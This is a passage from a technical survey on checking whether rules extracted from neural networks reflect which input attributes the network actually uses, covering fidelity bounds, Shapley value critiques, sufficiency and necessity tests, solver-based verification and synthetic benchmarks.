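Decision trees rarely meet the second requirement. One tree for the loan network tests income, home ownership, credit history and debts, in that order. Five of its seven paths contain a redundant condition. For example, one path is "steady income, no home, long credit history, no debts: approve". The condition "no home" is redundant, and it appears only because the tree tests home ownership before credit history and debts.

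Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, prove that for some functions, every decision tree has a path with redundant conditions. One such function outputs 1 if at least one of *m* attributes is 1. A tree can stop if the first attribute it tests is 1 but must test another if it is 0. The longest path to an output of 1 therefore requires *m* − 1 attributes to be 0 and the last to be 1, although the last condition alone guarantees the output. With twenty attributes, nineteen of the twenty conditions on that path are redundant.

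They also measured redundancy in trees trained on 67 public datasets. On average, 32.1% of the paths had at least one redundant condition in trees from a learner called Interpretable AI, and 46.9% did in trees from one called ITI. The affected paths covered 20.1% and 37.7% of all possible inputs, respectively. Four trees from other papers, built by algorithms that search for the smallest accurate tree, also had redundant conditions in between 55% and 75% of their paths. All 24 of the textbook and survey trees in their list had some too.

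The figures were more extreme for deep trees. One path in a tree for thyroid disease had length 40, but five or six attributes were enough to guarantee its output. Part of the gap probably comes from repeated tests of the same attribute, which Izza and colleagues note are common in ITI trees.

A redundant condition doesn't prove that its attribute matters, but the attribute may still influence the output. In the "at least one" function, the attributes in the redundant conditions all matter for other inputs. The percentages above therefore don't mean that a third or more of the paths contain attributes without influence.

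Izza and colleagues also checked each condition against the tree's own outputs, which is the right comparison when the tree is the model. An extracted tree has to be compared with the network instead. A tree that splits once on $x_2$ has no redundant conditions, but as a description of the two-attribute network it contains only the wrong attribute. Removing redundancy within a tree is still fast. Their algorithm drops one attribute at a time from a path and checks whether the shortened path could lead to a different output. It took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree for the first learner.

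### What fidelity guarantees

Most extracted rule sets are not exact, so the absence of an attribute only puts an upper bound on its influence. If a rule set *R* omits attribute *i* and has fidelity 1 − ε on a distribution *D*, then the conditional influence of *i* on *D* is at most 2ε.

The proof uses an input $X$ drawn from *D* and a second input $X'$, which is the same as $X$ except that attribute *i* is redrawn from its distribution given the other attributes.

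1. $X'$ has the same distribution as $X$, because the redraw respects the correlations. The rule set therefore disagrees with the network with probability ε on each of them.
2. The rule set gives $X$ and $X'$ the same output, because they differ only in an attribute it never tests.
3. If the network gives them different outputs, the rule set must disagree with the network on at least one of the two.

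The probability of at least one disagreement is no more than the sum of the two separate probabilities:

$$\Pr[f(X)\neq f(X')]\;\leq\;\Pr[f(X)\neq R(X)]+\Pr[f(X')\neq R(X')]\;=\;2\varepsilon$$

The rule set "if $x_2=1$, output 1; otherwise output 0" omits $x_1$ and has an ε of 0.05, so the conditional influence of $x_1$ can be at most 0.10. The actual influence is 0.095, because two independent draws of $x_1$ for a given $x_2$ differ with probability 2 × 0.95 × 0.05.

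The interventional influence of $x_1$ is 0.5, because redrawing it with a fair coin toss changes its value half the time. The proof doesn't apply to this figure, since redrawing $x_1$ independently of $x_2$ produces inputs with a different distribution. On those inputs, the rule set's fidelity is only 0.5.

No other formula based on fidelity can give an upper limit on interventional influence either. As the agreement between the two attributes rises from 95% towards 100%, fidelity rises towards 1 and the conditional influence of $x_1$ falls towards zero, but its interventional influence stays at 0.5. Interventional influence can be even higher in other networks. Suppose a network receives a person's birth month from two databases and outputs 1 if they match. If they always match in the data, the rule "always output 1" has perfect fidelity and contains no attributes, but replacing one month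 with a random one changes the output in 11 cases out of 12 if all months are equally common.

#### Using the bound

The same proof works if several omitted attributes are redrawn together. Craven and Shavlik's trees for the DNA task, for example, had an average fidelity of 92.4%. For a tree with that fidelity, redrawing all the omitted attributes at once, conditional on the rest, would change the network's output at most 15.2% of the time. This bound still allows the omitted attributes considerable influence, but it is more informative than their absence from the tree alone.

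The bound also applies only to the average over the whole distribution. Suppose a lender's rule set omits gender and has a fidelity of 98%. Redrawing gender conditionally can change at most 4% of decisions overall. But all the disagreements between the rules and the network could fall within a group that makes up 4% of applicants. Fidelity within that group would then be 50%, and the bound for the group would be an uninformative 100%.

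A similar argument applies to attributes that are present. The rate at which a conditional redraw of an attribute changes the rule set's output can differ from the rate for the network by at most 2ε. This is because whenever a redraw changes the output of only one of them, the two must disagree on the original input, the redrawn input or both. If a rule set has 95% fidelity and a redraw changes its output 30% of the time, the redraw must change the network's output at least 20% of the time. For the $x_2$ rule, the rate is 9.5%, and subtracting 10% leaves no guarantee of any influence. A close proxy will never pass this test, since redrawing it never changes the network's output.

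Lakkaraju and Bastani use the same kind of inequality to show that explanations can mislead even when attributes aren't perfectly correlated. For a model that uses prohibited attributes, they consider three gaps. The first is the disagreement between the model and its best unrestricted explanation. The second is the disagreement between the model and the closest acceptable model, which doesn't use the prohibited attributes. The third is the fidelity lost by requiring an explanation of that acceptable model to be acceptable too. At least one acceptable explanation disagrees with the original model no more often than the sum of the first gap, twice the second, and the third. If the gaps are 1%, 1% and 0.5%, for example, there is an acceptable explanation with a fidelity of at least 96.5%.

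They built such an explanation for a model of bail decisions that tested race and gender directly. The explanation contained neither attribute and had a fidelity of 98.2%. By the bound above, redrawing race and gender together, conditional on everything else, could change only about 3.6% of the model's outputs. The high fidelity therefore limits one kind of influence, but not the kind most people would mean when they ask whether the model uses race.

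### Reasons for a single decision

Dependence is a property of the whole network, but an applicant usually wants to know about one decision. An abductive explanation of a decision is a minimal set of attributes whose current values guarantee the output, whatever values the other attributes take. Written as a rule, it is a prime implicant that applies to the input. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of attributes whose values can be changed to alter the output while the rest stay fixed.

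Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, give an example with three yes-or-no attributes, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$. The output equals $x_2$ if $x_1=1$ and $x_3$ if $x_1=0$.

| Input ($x_1,x_2,x_3$) | Output | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations | Relevant attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | {$x_1,x_2$} and {$x_2,x_3$} | {$x_2$} and {$x_1,x_3$} | all three |
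| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | {$x_1,x_2$} | {$x_1$} and {$x_2$} | $x_1$ and $x_2$ |

For the first input, $x_1=1$ and $x_2=1$ guarantee an output of 1. So do $x_2=1$ and $x_3=1$, because the output is then 1 whichever way the switch is set. For the second input, the only minimal set of values that guarantees the output is $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$.

An attribute is relevant to a decision if it appears in at least one abductive explanation. The same attributes appear in the contrastive explanations, because the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal sets that share an attribute with every contrastive explanation. The third attribute is therefore relevant to the first decision but irrelevant to the second, even though the same network made both.

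Relevancy also includes attributes that can change the decision only in combination with others. For the loan applicant who meets the conditions of all three approval rules, each rule is an abductive explanation. Home ownership, credit history and debts are therefore relevant, although only a change in income can reverse the approval by itself. The contrastive explanations are income alone and any two of the other three attributes.

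A network depends on an attribute exactly when the attribute is relevant to at least one decision. If changing only that attribute changes the output for some input, the attribute is a contrastive explanation for the decision on that input. Conversely, an attribute in an abductive explanation is part of a prime implicant, so the network depends on it. An extracted rule that applies to a person therefore shows which attributes are relevant to that person's decision only if the rule is true of the network and has no redundant conditions.

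### The dispute over Shapley values

Attribution scores don't always reflect whether an attribute is relevant. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, give an example in which an irrelevant attribute has the highest Shapley value. Their model has four yes-or-no attributes and outputs 1 only if $x_1=0$ and exactly one of the others is 1. When all four are 0, the output is 0. The only abductive explanation is {$x_2,x_3,x_4$}, since the output is 0 whenever those three are 0, whatever $x_1$ is. So $x_1$ is irrelevant, but its Shapley value is 0.172, while each relevant attribute has a value of −0.120.

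The score depends on how learning $x_1$ changes the expected output. With all inputs equally likely, the model outputs 1 in 3 of 16 cases. When $x_1=0$ is known, it outputs 1 in 3 of 8. Learning $x_1$ raises the expected output at every stage except the last, when the other three values are known and the output is certain to be 0. Averaging these changes over all the orders in which the values can be learned gives $x_1$ a large positive score. The four scores add up to −3/16, which is the actual output minus the average output.

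An attribute can also have a Shapley value of zero even though it guarantees the output by itself. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a model with two yes-or-no attributes that outputs 1 whenever $x_1=1$. If $x_1=0$, it outputs −0.5 when $x_2=0$ and 1.5 when $x_2=1$. For the input (1, 1), $x_1$ guarantees the output, but its Shapley value is zero. Learning $x_1$ first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, while learning it after $x_2$ lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1, so the two effects cancel. The irrelevant $x_2$ gets a Shapley value of 0.25.

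#### How often it happens

Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no attributes. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant attribute outranked a relevant one for at least one input. The most striking failure, in which an irrelevant attribute came first, occurred in only 1.9% of the functions and in 1,664 of about 1.05 million individual decisions (0.16%). Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, prove that functions with these problems exist for any number of attributes above a minimum of two or three, but the proof doesn't determine how common they are.

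In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) answer the objection that such examples are artificial by analysing two published decision trees, one for a medical diagnosis and one for judging whether fruit is ripe. An irrelevant attribute outranked a relevant one for 151 of 768 possible inputs in the first tree and for 82 of 486 in the second. They add that a single counterexample is enough to refute a theory. That is fair if the theory is that Shapley values always rank relevant attributes above irrelevant ones, but someone deciding whether to use the scores would still want to know how often the ranking is wrong.

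They also consider the objection that other versions of the Shapley value might do better, such as those that compare the input with a fixed baseline, but their initial experiments suggested that baselines made the problem worse. Choosing between the interventional and conditional versions wouldn't help in the examples above, because the attributes there are independent and the two versions therefore give the same values.

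#### Whether relevancy is the right standard

The most serious objection is that Shapley values and relevancy measure different things. Huang and Marques-Silva reply that they can't see what meaning the scores could have that would keep them from misleading people. They cite Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who promised in a 2010 paper that an attribute with no influence on the prediction would get a contribution of zero.

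The objection seems mathematically correct. If a network doesn't depend on an attribute, the attribute's exact interventional Shapley value is always zero, so a nonzero value proves dependence. The four-attribute model depends on $x_1$, because $x_1=1$ forces the output to be 0, and an output of 1 is more likely once $x_1$ is known to be 0. But Huang and Marques-Silva are right that people will misread the score if they take it to rank the reasons for a particular decision. In the four-attribute example, the top-ranked attribute is not part of any minimal reason for the output, and changing it alone would not change the decision.

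The critics have since narrowed their claim. In 2023, Marques-Silva and Huang called the concept of Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed". *The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the problem entirely to the characteristic function, which assigns a number, usually the expected output, to each set of known attributes. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) had already proposed replacement functions that keep Shapley's averaging. The version that Létoffé and colleagues describe assigns 1 to a set of attributes if its values guarantee the output and 0 if they don't. In the four-attribute example, only sets that contain $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ are assigned 1, so those three attributes score one third each and $x_1$ scores zero.

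Létoffé and colleagues compared the corrected scores with those from the SHAP tool on eleven datasets, measuring how much the rankings overlapped, with 1 meaning a perfect match. Average overlap ranged from 0 on images of handwritten digits to 0.84 on the iris dataset. The rankings differed widely on most of the datasets, but their conclusion that there is essentially no correlation is too strong for iris. They also quote researchers who acknowledge SHAP's limitations but defend it by pointing to its record in published discoveries. They reply that popularity can't establish rigor, and that the main conclusions drawn with SHAP need reassessment.

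For complex models, the tool that computes the corrected scores can't check a guarantee over every possible input, so it checks only a sample. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ always had the same value in a sample of inputs to the two-attribute network, fixing $x_2$ would appear to guarantee the output. The tool would then give $x_1$ and $x_2$ equal scores, even though $x_2$ doesn't affect the network's output.

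## Testing a rule by changing the network's inputs

Anyone who can run a network can test a rule on it by changing some inputs and comparing the outputs. Unlike in audits with planted flaws, the tester doesn't need to know in advance which attributes matter. These tests also work on rules that are false for some inputs, which the proofs in the previous section don't cover. A sufficiency test checks whether the rule's conditions are enough to produce the output. A necessity test checks whether each condition affects the output, and a threshold test checks whether the output changes at the rule's cut-off value.

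### Holding the conditions fixed

In a sufficiency test, the tester holds the rule's conditions fixed, replaces everything else with random values and records how often the output stays the same. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, built a method that searches for rules that pass this test. For an input *x* and a set of conditions *A*, they define precision as

$$\text{prec}(A)=\Pr_{Z\sim D(\cdot\mid A)}\left[f(Z)=f(x)\right],$$

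where *D*(·|*A*) is the distribution of altered inputs that meet the conditions. An anchor is a set of conditions that *x* meets and whose precision reaches a chosen level, which was 95% in their experiments. The search starts from an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping the ten most precise candidates at each step. It samples altered inputs until it is confident enough that a candidate passes or fails. Among the rules that pass, it returns the one with the highest coverage.

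On test data from three datasets, anchors for a neural network had an average precision of 93.4% to 96.7%. Their average coverage was only 1.1% to 16.6%, so a typical anchor applies to few inputs. Anchors get longer near a decision boundary. For one person whose predicted chance of a high income was 57%, the anchor contained nine of the twelve attributes, including race and sex, because almost any change reversed the prediction.

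A rule's high precision is evidence about its conditions as a group. In the loan network, the rule "steady income, owns a home, no debts" has a precision of 100%, and the precision stays at 100% when "is married" is added. To learn about one condition, the tester has to delete it from the rule and see whether precision falls.

Even then, the result depends on how the tester fills in the other attributes. One example is the rule "if the applicant is married and owns a home, approve" in the town where marriage is a proxy for a steady income. If the tester samples only applicants who meet the conditions, precision is 100% with the marriage condition and 50% without it, so marriage looks important. If the tester instead takes random applicants and overwrites their marriage and home entries, precision is 37.5% with or without the marriage condition, which correctly shows that marriage doesn't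 influence the network.

Ribeiro and colleagues describe fixing the conditions and sampling the rest of the row as a whole, which sounds like overwriting entries, but their formula uses a conditional distribution, which suggests selecting rows that already meet the conditions. The difference affects their conclusion that a model of re-arrest is unfair for bail decisions because race and gender feature prominently in its anchors. That conclusion follows if the tester overwrites entries, but if the tester selects matching people, race could appear in an anchor only because it is correlated with something else the model uses.

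### Breaking one condition at a time

A necessity test starts with inputs that meet the rule's conditions and for which the network gives the output the rule predicts. The tester changes only one attribute, so that its condition no longer holds, and records how often the output is different. The table applies this test to the loan rule "steady income, owns a home, no debts", using the original applicant pool, in which the attributes are unrelated and each is present in half of applicants.

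| Condition | Output flips when it is broken | Precision after deleting it |
|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 100% | 50% |
| Owns a home | 50% | 75% |
| No debts | 50% | 75% |
| Married, if added to the rule | 0 | 100% |

The two columns agree because deleting a condition from a rule lets the attribute take the value that violates that condition half the time, so the rule's precision falls by half the flip rate.

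A single flip proves that the network depends on the attribute, since nothing else changed. Finding no flips is weaker evidence. If 1,000 independently sampled cases produce none, the true flip rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The test also has to include cases where the attribute could matter. In the town, everyone who meets this rule's conditions also has a long credit history, so making "owns a home" false never flips the output. The network still depends on home ownership, which the tester would see by trying applicants with debts, whom this rule doesn't cover.

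Tests of sufficiency and necessity can give different results. Suppose a network outputs 1 if *x*₁ or *x*₂ is 1, and 0 otherwise, and the input is (1, 1). Setting either attribute to 0 leaves the output at 1, because the other attribute is still 1. Setting both to 0 changes the output. A tester who breaks one condition at a time would therefore find no influence, even though the two attributes fully determine the output. The sufficiency test does detect their influence, because holding either attribute at 1 keeps the output at 1 whatever the other attribute's value. If the network instead outputs 1 only when both attributes are 1, breaking either condition changes the output, but neither condition is sufficient alone.

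*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) therefore applies both ideas to sets of attributes, much as Datta and colleagues did for influence. *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026), which explains predictions from time series, combines the two ideas in one number, the probability that the output stays the same when only the selected part of the input is kept and changes when that part is removed. For the "or" network at (1, 1), *x*₁ alone fails the second requirement, while *x*₁ and *x*₂ together meet both. The number of sets to test grows quickly with the length of the rule. A rule with five conditions has 31 non-empty sets to break, and one with twenty has more than a million. Testing only the pairs among twenty conditions takes 190 combinations and would still catch the "or" case.

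### Crossing the threshold

Rules about numerical attributes also contain cut-off values, such as "income above 42,500". An attribute can matter even if the rule puts the cut-off in the wrong place. Suppose a network approves applicants who earn more than 40,000, but the training data contain nobody between 35,000 and 50,000. A tree learner that places its cut-offs halfway between neighbouring examples would choose 42,500 and still match the network on every training example. Lowering an approved applicant's income to 20,000 would flip the output and appear to confirm the rule. Moving an applicant's income from 42,000 to 43,000 would not flip it, which shows that the cut-off is wrong. Testing a wider range of incomes would show that the output changes at 40,000.

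The tester should draw a separate curve for each input, showing how the output changes as a single attribute varies. These curves are called individual conditional expectation plots. Their average, the partial dependence plot, can hide an effect. For example, if crossing the threshold turns half of the refusals into approvals and an equal number of approvals into refusals, the average stays flat.

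Some rules have cut-offs that aren't meant to mark a change in the output. Thrun's robot-arm rule set an upper limit of 90.5° on the second joint because the proof worked up to that angle. The arm may also be safe at larger angles, so an output that stays the same past 90.5° wouldn't count against the rule.

### Choosing replacement values

Changing one attribute alone can create impossible inputs. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) points out that shuffling pregnancy status would test a model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. A model has no training examples of such people, so it has to extrapolate, and both papers argue that the resulting importance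 scores are unreliable.

Hooker and Mentch tested permutation importance on simulated data with a known formula. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten attributes plus a little noise, and five of the attributes had a weight of 1. They trained linear models, neural networks and random forests (large collections of decision trees) on the data. When the attributes were unrelated, permutation importance ranked them correctly for all three kinds of model. When two of the five equally weighted attributes had a correlation of 0.9, it ranked those two above the other three for neural networks and random forests, and often above an attribute with a weight of 1.2. For linear models, the ranking was still correct.

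Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend independent replacement by distinguishing a person's real attributes from the values entered into a program. Income and home ownership may have common causes in the real world, but the program accepts any combination of entries, and only the entries cause its output. On this view, the inflated scores in the simulation may be right about the trained models, which may respond strongly to those attributes outside the training data, even though the scores are wrong about the formula that generated the data. A loan experiment in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* supports this view. Changing applicants' attributes in the order suggested by interventional SHAP values lowered their predicted risk of default much more than using the order suggested by conditional SHAP values.

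The reply is convincing about dependence, but measuring conditional influence requires realistic inputs. Borgonovo and colleagues generate them by converting each attribute to a bell-curve scale and predicting it from the other attributes. They then shuffle only the prediction errors among the records and convert the results back. If a particular statistical model of the correlations holds, the altered inputs have the same distribution as the originals. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) likewise runs the sufficiency test on realistic inputs, using a model of how the attributes occur together.

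However, realistic replacement can't separate perfect duplicates, such as home ownership and credit history in the town. The threshold test avoids much of this conflict. Another method from Borgonovo and colleagues compares the outputs at the two ends of a narrow interval around an attribute's actual value. Small steps like these keep the altered inputs close to real ones, even when the attributes are strongly correlated.

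### Measures that don't start from a rule

Researchers measured the effect of inputs on networks long before these tests, sometimes to choose attributes for rules. One early measure, the causal index, uses only the weights. El Mekkaoui and colleagues explain that it multiplies the weights along each path from an input to an output and adds up the products. The loan network has no hidden layers, so the index for each attribute is that attribute's weight.

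The index is unreliable for networks with hidden layers because it leaves out the function that each unit applies. Suppose one ReLU unit receives *x*, another receives −*x*, and the output is their sum. The output is the absolute value of *x*, but the index is 1 − 1 = 0. The index can also be large for an input that has no effect, such as an input between 0 and 1 that feeds a unit that becomes active only above 5. Later sensitivity measures avoided this problem by varying the input and recording the output. One computes sensitivity over an attribute's whole range to find peaks at critical values, much like a threshold test.

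The average causal effect compares average outputs. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, define it for an attribute set to the value α as

$$\text{ACE}(x_i=\alpha)=\mathbb{E}\left[y\mid do(x_i=\alpha)\right]-\text{baseline}_i.$$

The *do* means setting the attribute to α while leaving the distribution of the others unchanged. The baseline is the average of the first term over all the values α can take. To save time, the method estimates that term from the attributes' means and covariances and the curvature of the network's function. It assumes that inputs don't cause one another, although they may share a cause. This assumption fails for networks that feed their own outputs back in as later inputs, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues rerun those networks after each change.

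Curves showing each input's average causal effect on a network's output were compared with a decision tree for the iris dataset, in which the task is to identify a flower's species from four measurements. In the range of petal widths that the tree assigned to each species, petal width had a strongly positive average effect on the network's output for that species. This supports the tree's choice of attribute, but an average can't show where the predicted species changes for a particular flower, and it can miss joint effects. For the XOR of two unrelated attributes, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, setting either one to 0 or 1 leaves the average output at 0.5, so both have an average causal effect of zero.

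Chattopadhyay and colleagues also trained a recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, on sequences in which only the first three items were relevant to the label. The network was 98.94% accurate, but their method attributed no effect to the third item. To check this, they replaced each item with random noise in a million test sequences. Replacing the first item changed 1,956 predictions, the second changed 9, and the third changed none. The average test error rose at most from 0.01059 to 0.01072, so it would have been a poor measure of these effects. The experiment gives no evidence that a rule including the third item would describe the network, even if it described the labels well.

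#### Sufficient input subsets

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, apply a sufficiency test without first extracting a rule. They look for a small set of attributes that keeps the network's score above a decision threshold when every other attribute is masked, usually with its average value. The procedure is as follows:

1. Mask the attribute whose removal lowers the score least, and repeat until every attribute is masked.
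2. Restore the attributes in reverse order until the score reaches the threshold. The restored attributes form a sufficient input subset.
3. Mask that subset and search the remaining attributes for another one, stopping when they no longer support the decision.

For the "or" network at (1, 1), this finds two subsets, each containing one attribute. For a network that requires both attributes, it finds one subset that contains both.

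Carter and colleagues prove that masking any single member of a subset pushes the score below the threshold, so an attribute that the network ignores can't appear in any of these subsets. An attribute's presence in a subset is therefore good evidence that the network depends on it, provided that the masking value is a valid input.

An input's absence from the rules isn't evidence that it has no influence, because the subsets can't overlap. For the loan applicant with a steady income, a home, a long credit history and no debts, masking each missing entry with 0.5 gives income and a home a total of 6 + 4 + 2 − 2 − 9 = 1, which is enough for approval. Once both are masked, the remaining attributes don't support approval, so the search stops without including credit history or debts. Masking by averages can also be a weak test. Income and a home don't guarantee approval, since a real applicant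 who has both, but also has debts and no credit history, gets a total of −3.

### Proving a rule instead of sampling

Sampling can miss a rare counterexample, but a solver can sometimes prove that none exists. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that extracts rules about a network's internal units and passes them to a solver called Marabou. The tool records one layer's activations for many inputs and fits a decision tree that predicts the network's output from those activations. For a rule that predicts a particular digit in an image, the solver searches for a counterexample, an input that meets the rule's conditions but for which the network scores another digit higher. If the solver finds one or runs out of time, the tool shrinks the region being searched and tries again, down to a single known example if necessary.

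The solver took 15 seconds to prove a rule for the digit 5 that covered 4,332 training images. The rule's conditions were on the network's last layer, which probably made the proof easier. For a rule about the digit 2, based on an earlier layer, the solver ran for 20 minutes and ruled out six of the nine other digits but timed out on the rest. Even a successful proof covers only a limited region, because Prophecy restricts each input and internal unit to the range found in the examples that support the rule.

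To get conditions on input attributes, Prophecy starts with all the attribute values of one input and removes them one by one, as long as the solver can prove that the rest still guarantee the internal pattern. The remaining conditions resemble a prime implicant of the pattern rather than of the output. Other patterns may lead to the same output, so the pattern can depend on an attribute that the output doesn't need. A direct test of the attribute would delete its condition and use the solver to search for an input that meets the remaining conditions but produces a different output.

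#### How hard it is to check a rule

Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, proves that deciding whether a rule is true of a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. In such problems, a short piece of evidence can quickly confirm a "no" answer, but no known method is efficient in every case. For a false rule, the evidence is a list of which units are active and which of the rule's inequalities hold at some counterexample. Given that list, the remaining conditions are linear and easy to check.

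Wurm shows that the problem is hard by turning logical puzzles into networks. Each puzzle asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of requirements. The network can output 1 if such an assignment exists, and otherwise its output stays below 1. Checking the rule "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" therefore solves the puzzle. This is a worst-case result, so it is compatible with Prophecy's 15-second proof, but it means no known solver is guaranteed to finish quickly on every rule.

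Wurm also studies two properties of whole rule sets. A set is consistent, in a different sense from the 1995 criteria, if some network could satisfy all its rules. It is exhaustive if the rules allow at most one output for every input. Both properties are co-NP-hard to check for rules with ordinary conditions on single attributes. Inconsistency matters for judging influence because at least one rule in an inconsistent set must be false of the network.

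No finite set of ordinary rules can fully determine a ReLU network whose inputs and outputs vary continuously, unless the output is constant. Wherever the output varies, the rules must allow a range of values, so a slightly different network could satisfy the same rules while producing those values at different inputs. For example, a rule might limit a house price to between 200,000 and 300,000 without mentioning the attributes that move the price within that range. This limit doesn't apply to exact rule sets for decisions such as "approve" and "refuse".

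### Retraining without the attribute

Another common test is to delete an attribute from the data, train a new model and check whether it predicts less accurately. Hooker and Mentch recommend this kind of test because it avoids impossible inputs. But the test measures whether good predictions require the attribute, and the original network may rely on one that isn't required.

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, define the two kinds of irrelevance separately. An attribute is irrelevant to a fitted function if the function doesn't depend on it. It is irrelevant to prediction if

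$$R^*_{-j}-R^*=0,$$

where $R^*$ is the lowest expected error that a given class of models can achieve with all the attributes, and $R^*_{-j}$ is the lowest without attribute *j*.

If two attributes always match in the data, a network may use one and ignore the other. Deleting the one it uses and retraining doesn't reduce accuracy, because the new network can use the duplicate. The original network still depends on the deleted attribute. Conversely, a badly trained lending network may ignore income even though income would improve its predictions. An auditor who removes race, retrains and finds the same accuracy has therefore learned that an equally accurate model can do without race. To find out whether the lender's current model uses race, the auditor has to change the race entries in that model's inputs.

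## Experiments where the influential inputs are known

Changing a network's inputs can show whether one rule contains the right attributes, but not how often an extraction method picks the wrong ones. Measuring that requires many cases where the influential attributes are known. One way to create them is to invent a formula, use it to label artificial examples, train a network on them and check whether the extracted rules contain the formula's attributes, although the network may have learned something other than the formula.

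### Knowing the data is not knowing the network

Researchers call the known answer the ground truth. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish two meanings of the term. It can refer to the attributes that determined the labels, or to the attributes that influence the trained model's predictions, including any it shouldn't be using. A rule that describes the network has to match the second set of attributes.

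Suppose the formula uses $x_1$ and $x_2$, but the extracted rules contain $x_1$ and $x_3$. Either the extraction failed or the network does use $x_3$. Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, calls this the blame problem, because the experimenter can't tell whether the explanation or the model is at fault. This problem affects one published benchmark of artificial clusters. Its official answer gives the horizontal attribute no importance for one cluster, although the trained network's nearest decision boundary separates the cluster by that attribute. Conversely, rules that contain $x_1$ and $x_2$ would pass the test even if the network used $x_3$.

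Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, deliberately produced such a mismatch. They trained a network on two images, one per class. The first had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near an edge, and the second had round objects in both places. The network classified both images correctly. It was still always right when shown only the edge objects, but it was right half the time, which is chance, when shown only the central ones. This shows that the edge object is sufficient and the central one isn't, which doesn't quite support their conclusion that the network had completely ignored the centre. To rule out any influence, they would have had to swap the central objects while leaving the edge objects in place. Still, perfect accuracy clearly didn't mean that the network relied on both objects.

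Accuracy could not show which object the network used here, because the two always occurred together and either one was enough to predict the class. When no other attribute can substitute for an attribute, high accuracy is much stronger evidence that the network uses it.

### Taking the answer from the model

Akhavan Rahnama prefers to test explanations on models simple enough to read. Logistic regression, for example, multiplies each attribute's value by its weight and adds up these contributions to get the log-odds of an outcome, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the outcome's probability. An explanation that disagrees with the contributions is wrong. But a method that works on such a model may still fail on a neural network, and each kind of model needs its own definition of a correct explanation.

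Another option is to build a network by hand. Zhang and colleagues set the weights of an image network so that it counts the pixels of certain colours and outputs the most common one. Its basic part is a group of units that recognises a whole number *N*:

$$I_{>i}(x)=\text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x-i)-\text{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big),\qquad I_N(x)=\text{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x)-I_{>N}(x)\big)$$

To recognise 5, the units test whether the input is above 4 and whether it is above 5, scoring each test 1 if true and 0 if false, and subtract the second score from the first. An input of 5 gives 1 − 0 = 1, while 4 gives 0 − 0 = 0 and 6 gives 1 − 1 = 0. Three such groups of units, one each for red, green and blue, together recognise a colour. The finished network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters. Every pixel of a target colour affects the count equally.

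Zhang and colleagues used this network to test attribution methods, and some of the results also apply to tests of rules. Two methods that compare an image with a blank version of it passed when the blank had the true background colour, a very dark grey, but failed when it was pure black. The replacement value therefore matters even when the difference is barely visible. They also checked three standard tests that rank attribution methods by removing or restoring pixels. When the network ignored unfamiliar colours, the tests' rankings correlated with the true ranking at 0.42, 0.61 and 0.81. When the network was changed to react unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might, the correlations fell to 0.02, 0.47 and 0.65. This supports the worry about impossible inputs, though a network with hand-set weights may differ from a trained one in other ways.

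Miró-Nicolau and colleagues instead train a network normally and measure what it does. Their data have three attributes, each with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. To find an attribute's true importance for an input, they lower it by one step and record the change in the network's output:

$$g_j=f(x)-f(x\text{ with }x_j\text{ lowered by one step})$$

The altered input still takes a value used for the training data, so that value isn't new to the network. The answer also stays valid even if the network predicts badly, because it comes from the network itself.

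One of the methods tested, LORE, builds local rules, which were converted into attribution scores. It scored 0.784 on a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match. Four widely used attribution methods scored between 0.560 and 0.642, and the gradient, which is the slope of the network's output, scored 0.980. The gradient was almost guaranteed to do well, since the change over one small step is nearly the same as the slope. LORE's second place is also hard to interpret, because if the true shares of importance were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, giving every attribute a third would already score 0.73. All three attributes also helped determine the labels, so the experiment didn't test whether LORE's rules include attributes that the network ignores.

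According to Akhavan Rahnama, even direct tests on the model can leave it unclear whether the explanation or the model is at fault. In one example, an explanation highlights a bird's body, but the model still recognises a bird after someone masks the body. Under the test, this counts against the explanation, but Akhavan Rahnama blames the model. Perhaps neither is at fault, because the body or the head alone may be enough for the model to recognise a bird.

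### Ten attributes, two of them relevant

Trieu and Son tested xDNN(ASP), their layer-by-layer extraction method, on 1,000 artificial examples with ten attributes, each a random number between 0 and 1. The label was the XOR of the first two attributes after rounding, so the other eight had no effect on it. In a harder version, the label was the XOR of the first three. The table gives average accuracy over five splits of the data.

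| Task | Tree trained directly on the data | Networks | Extracted rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two attributes | 84.4% | 95.1–96.3% | 92.6–94.0% |
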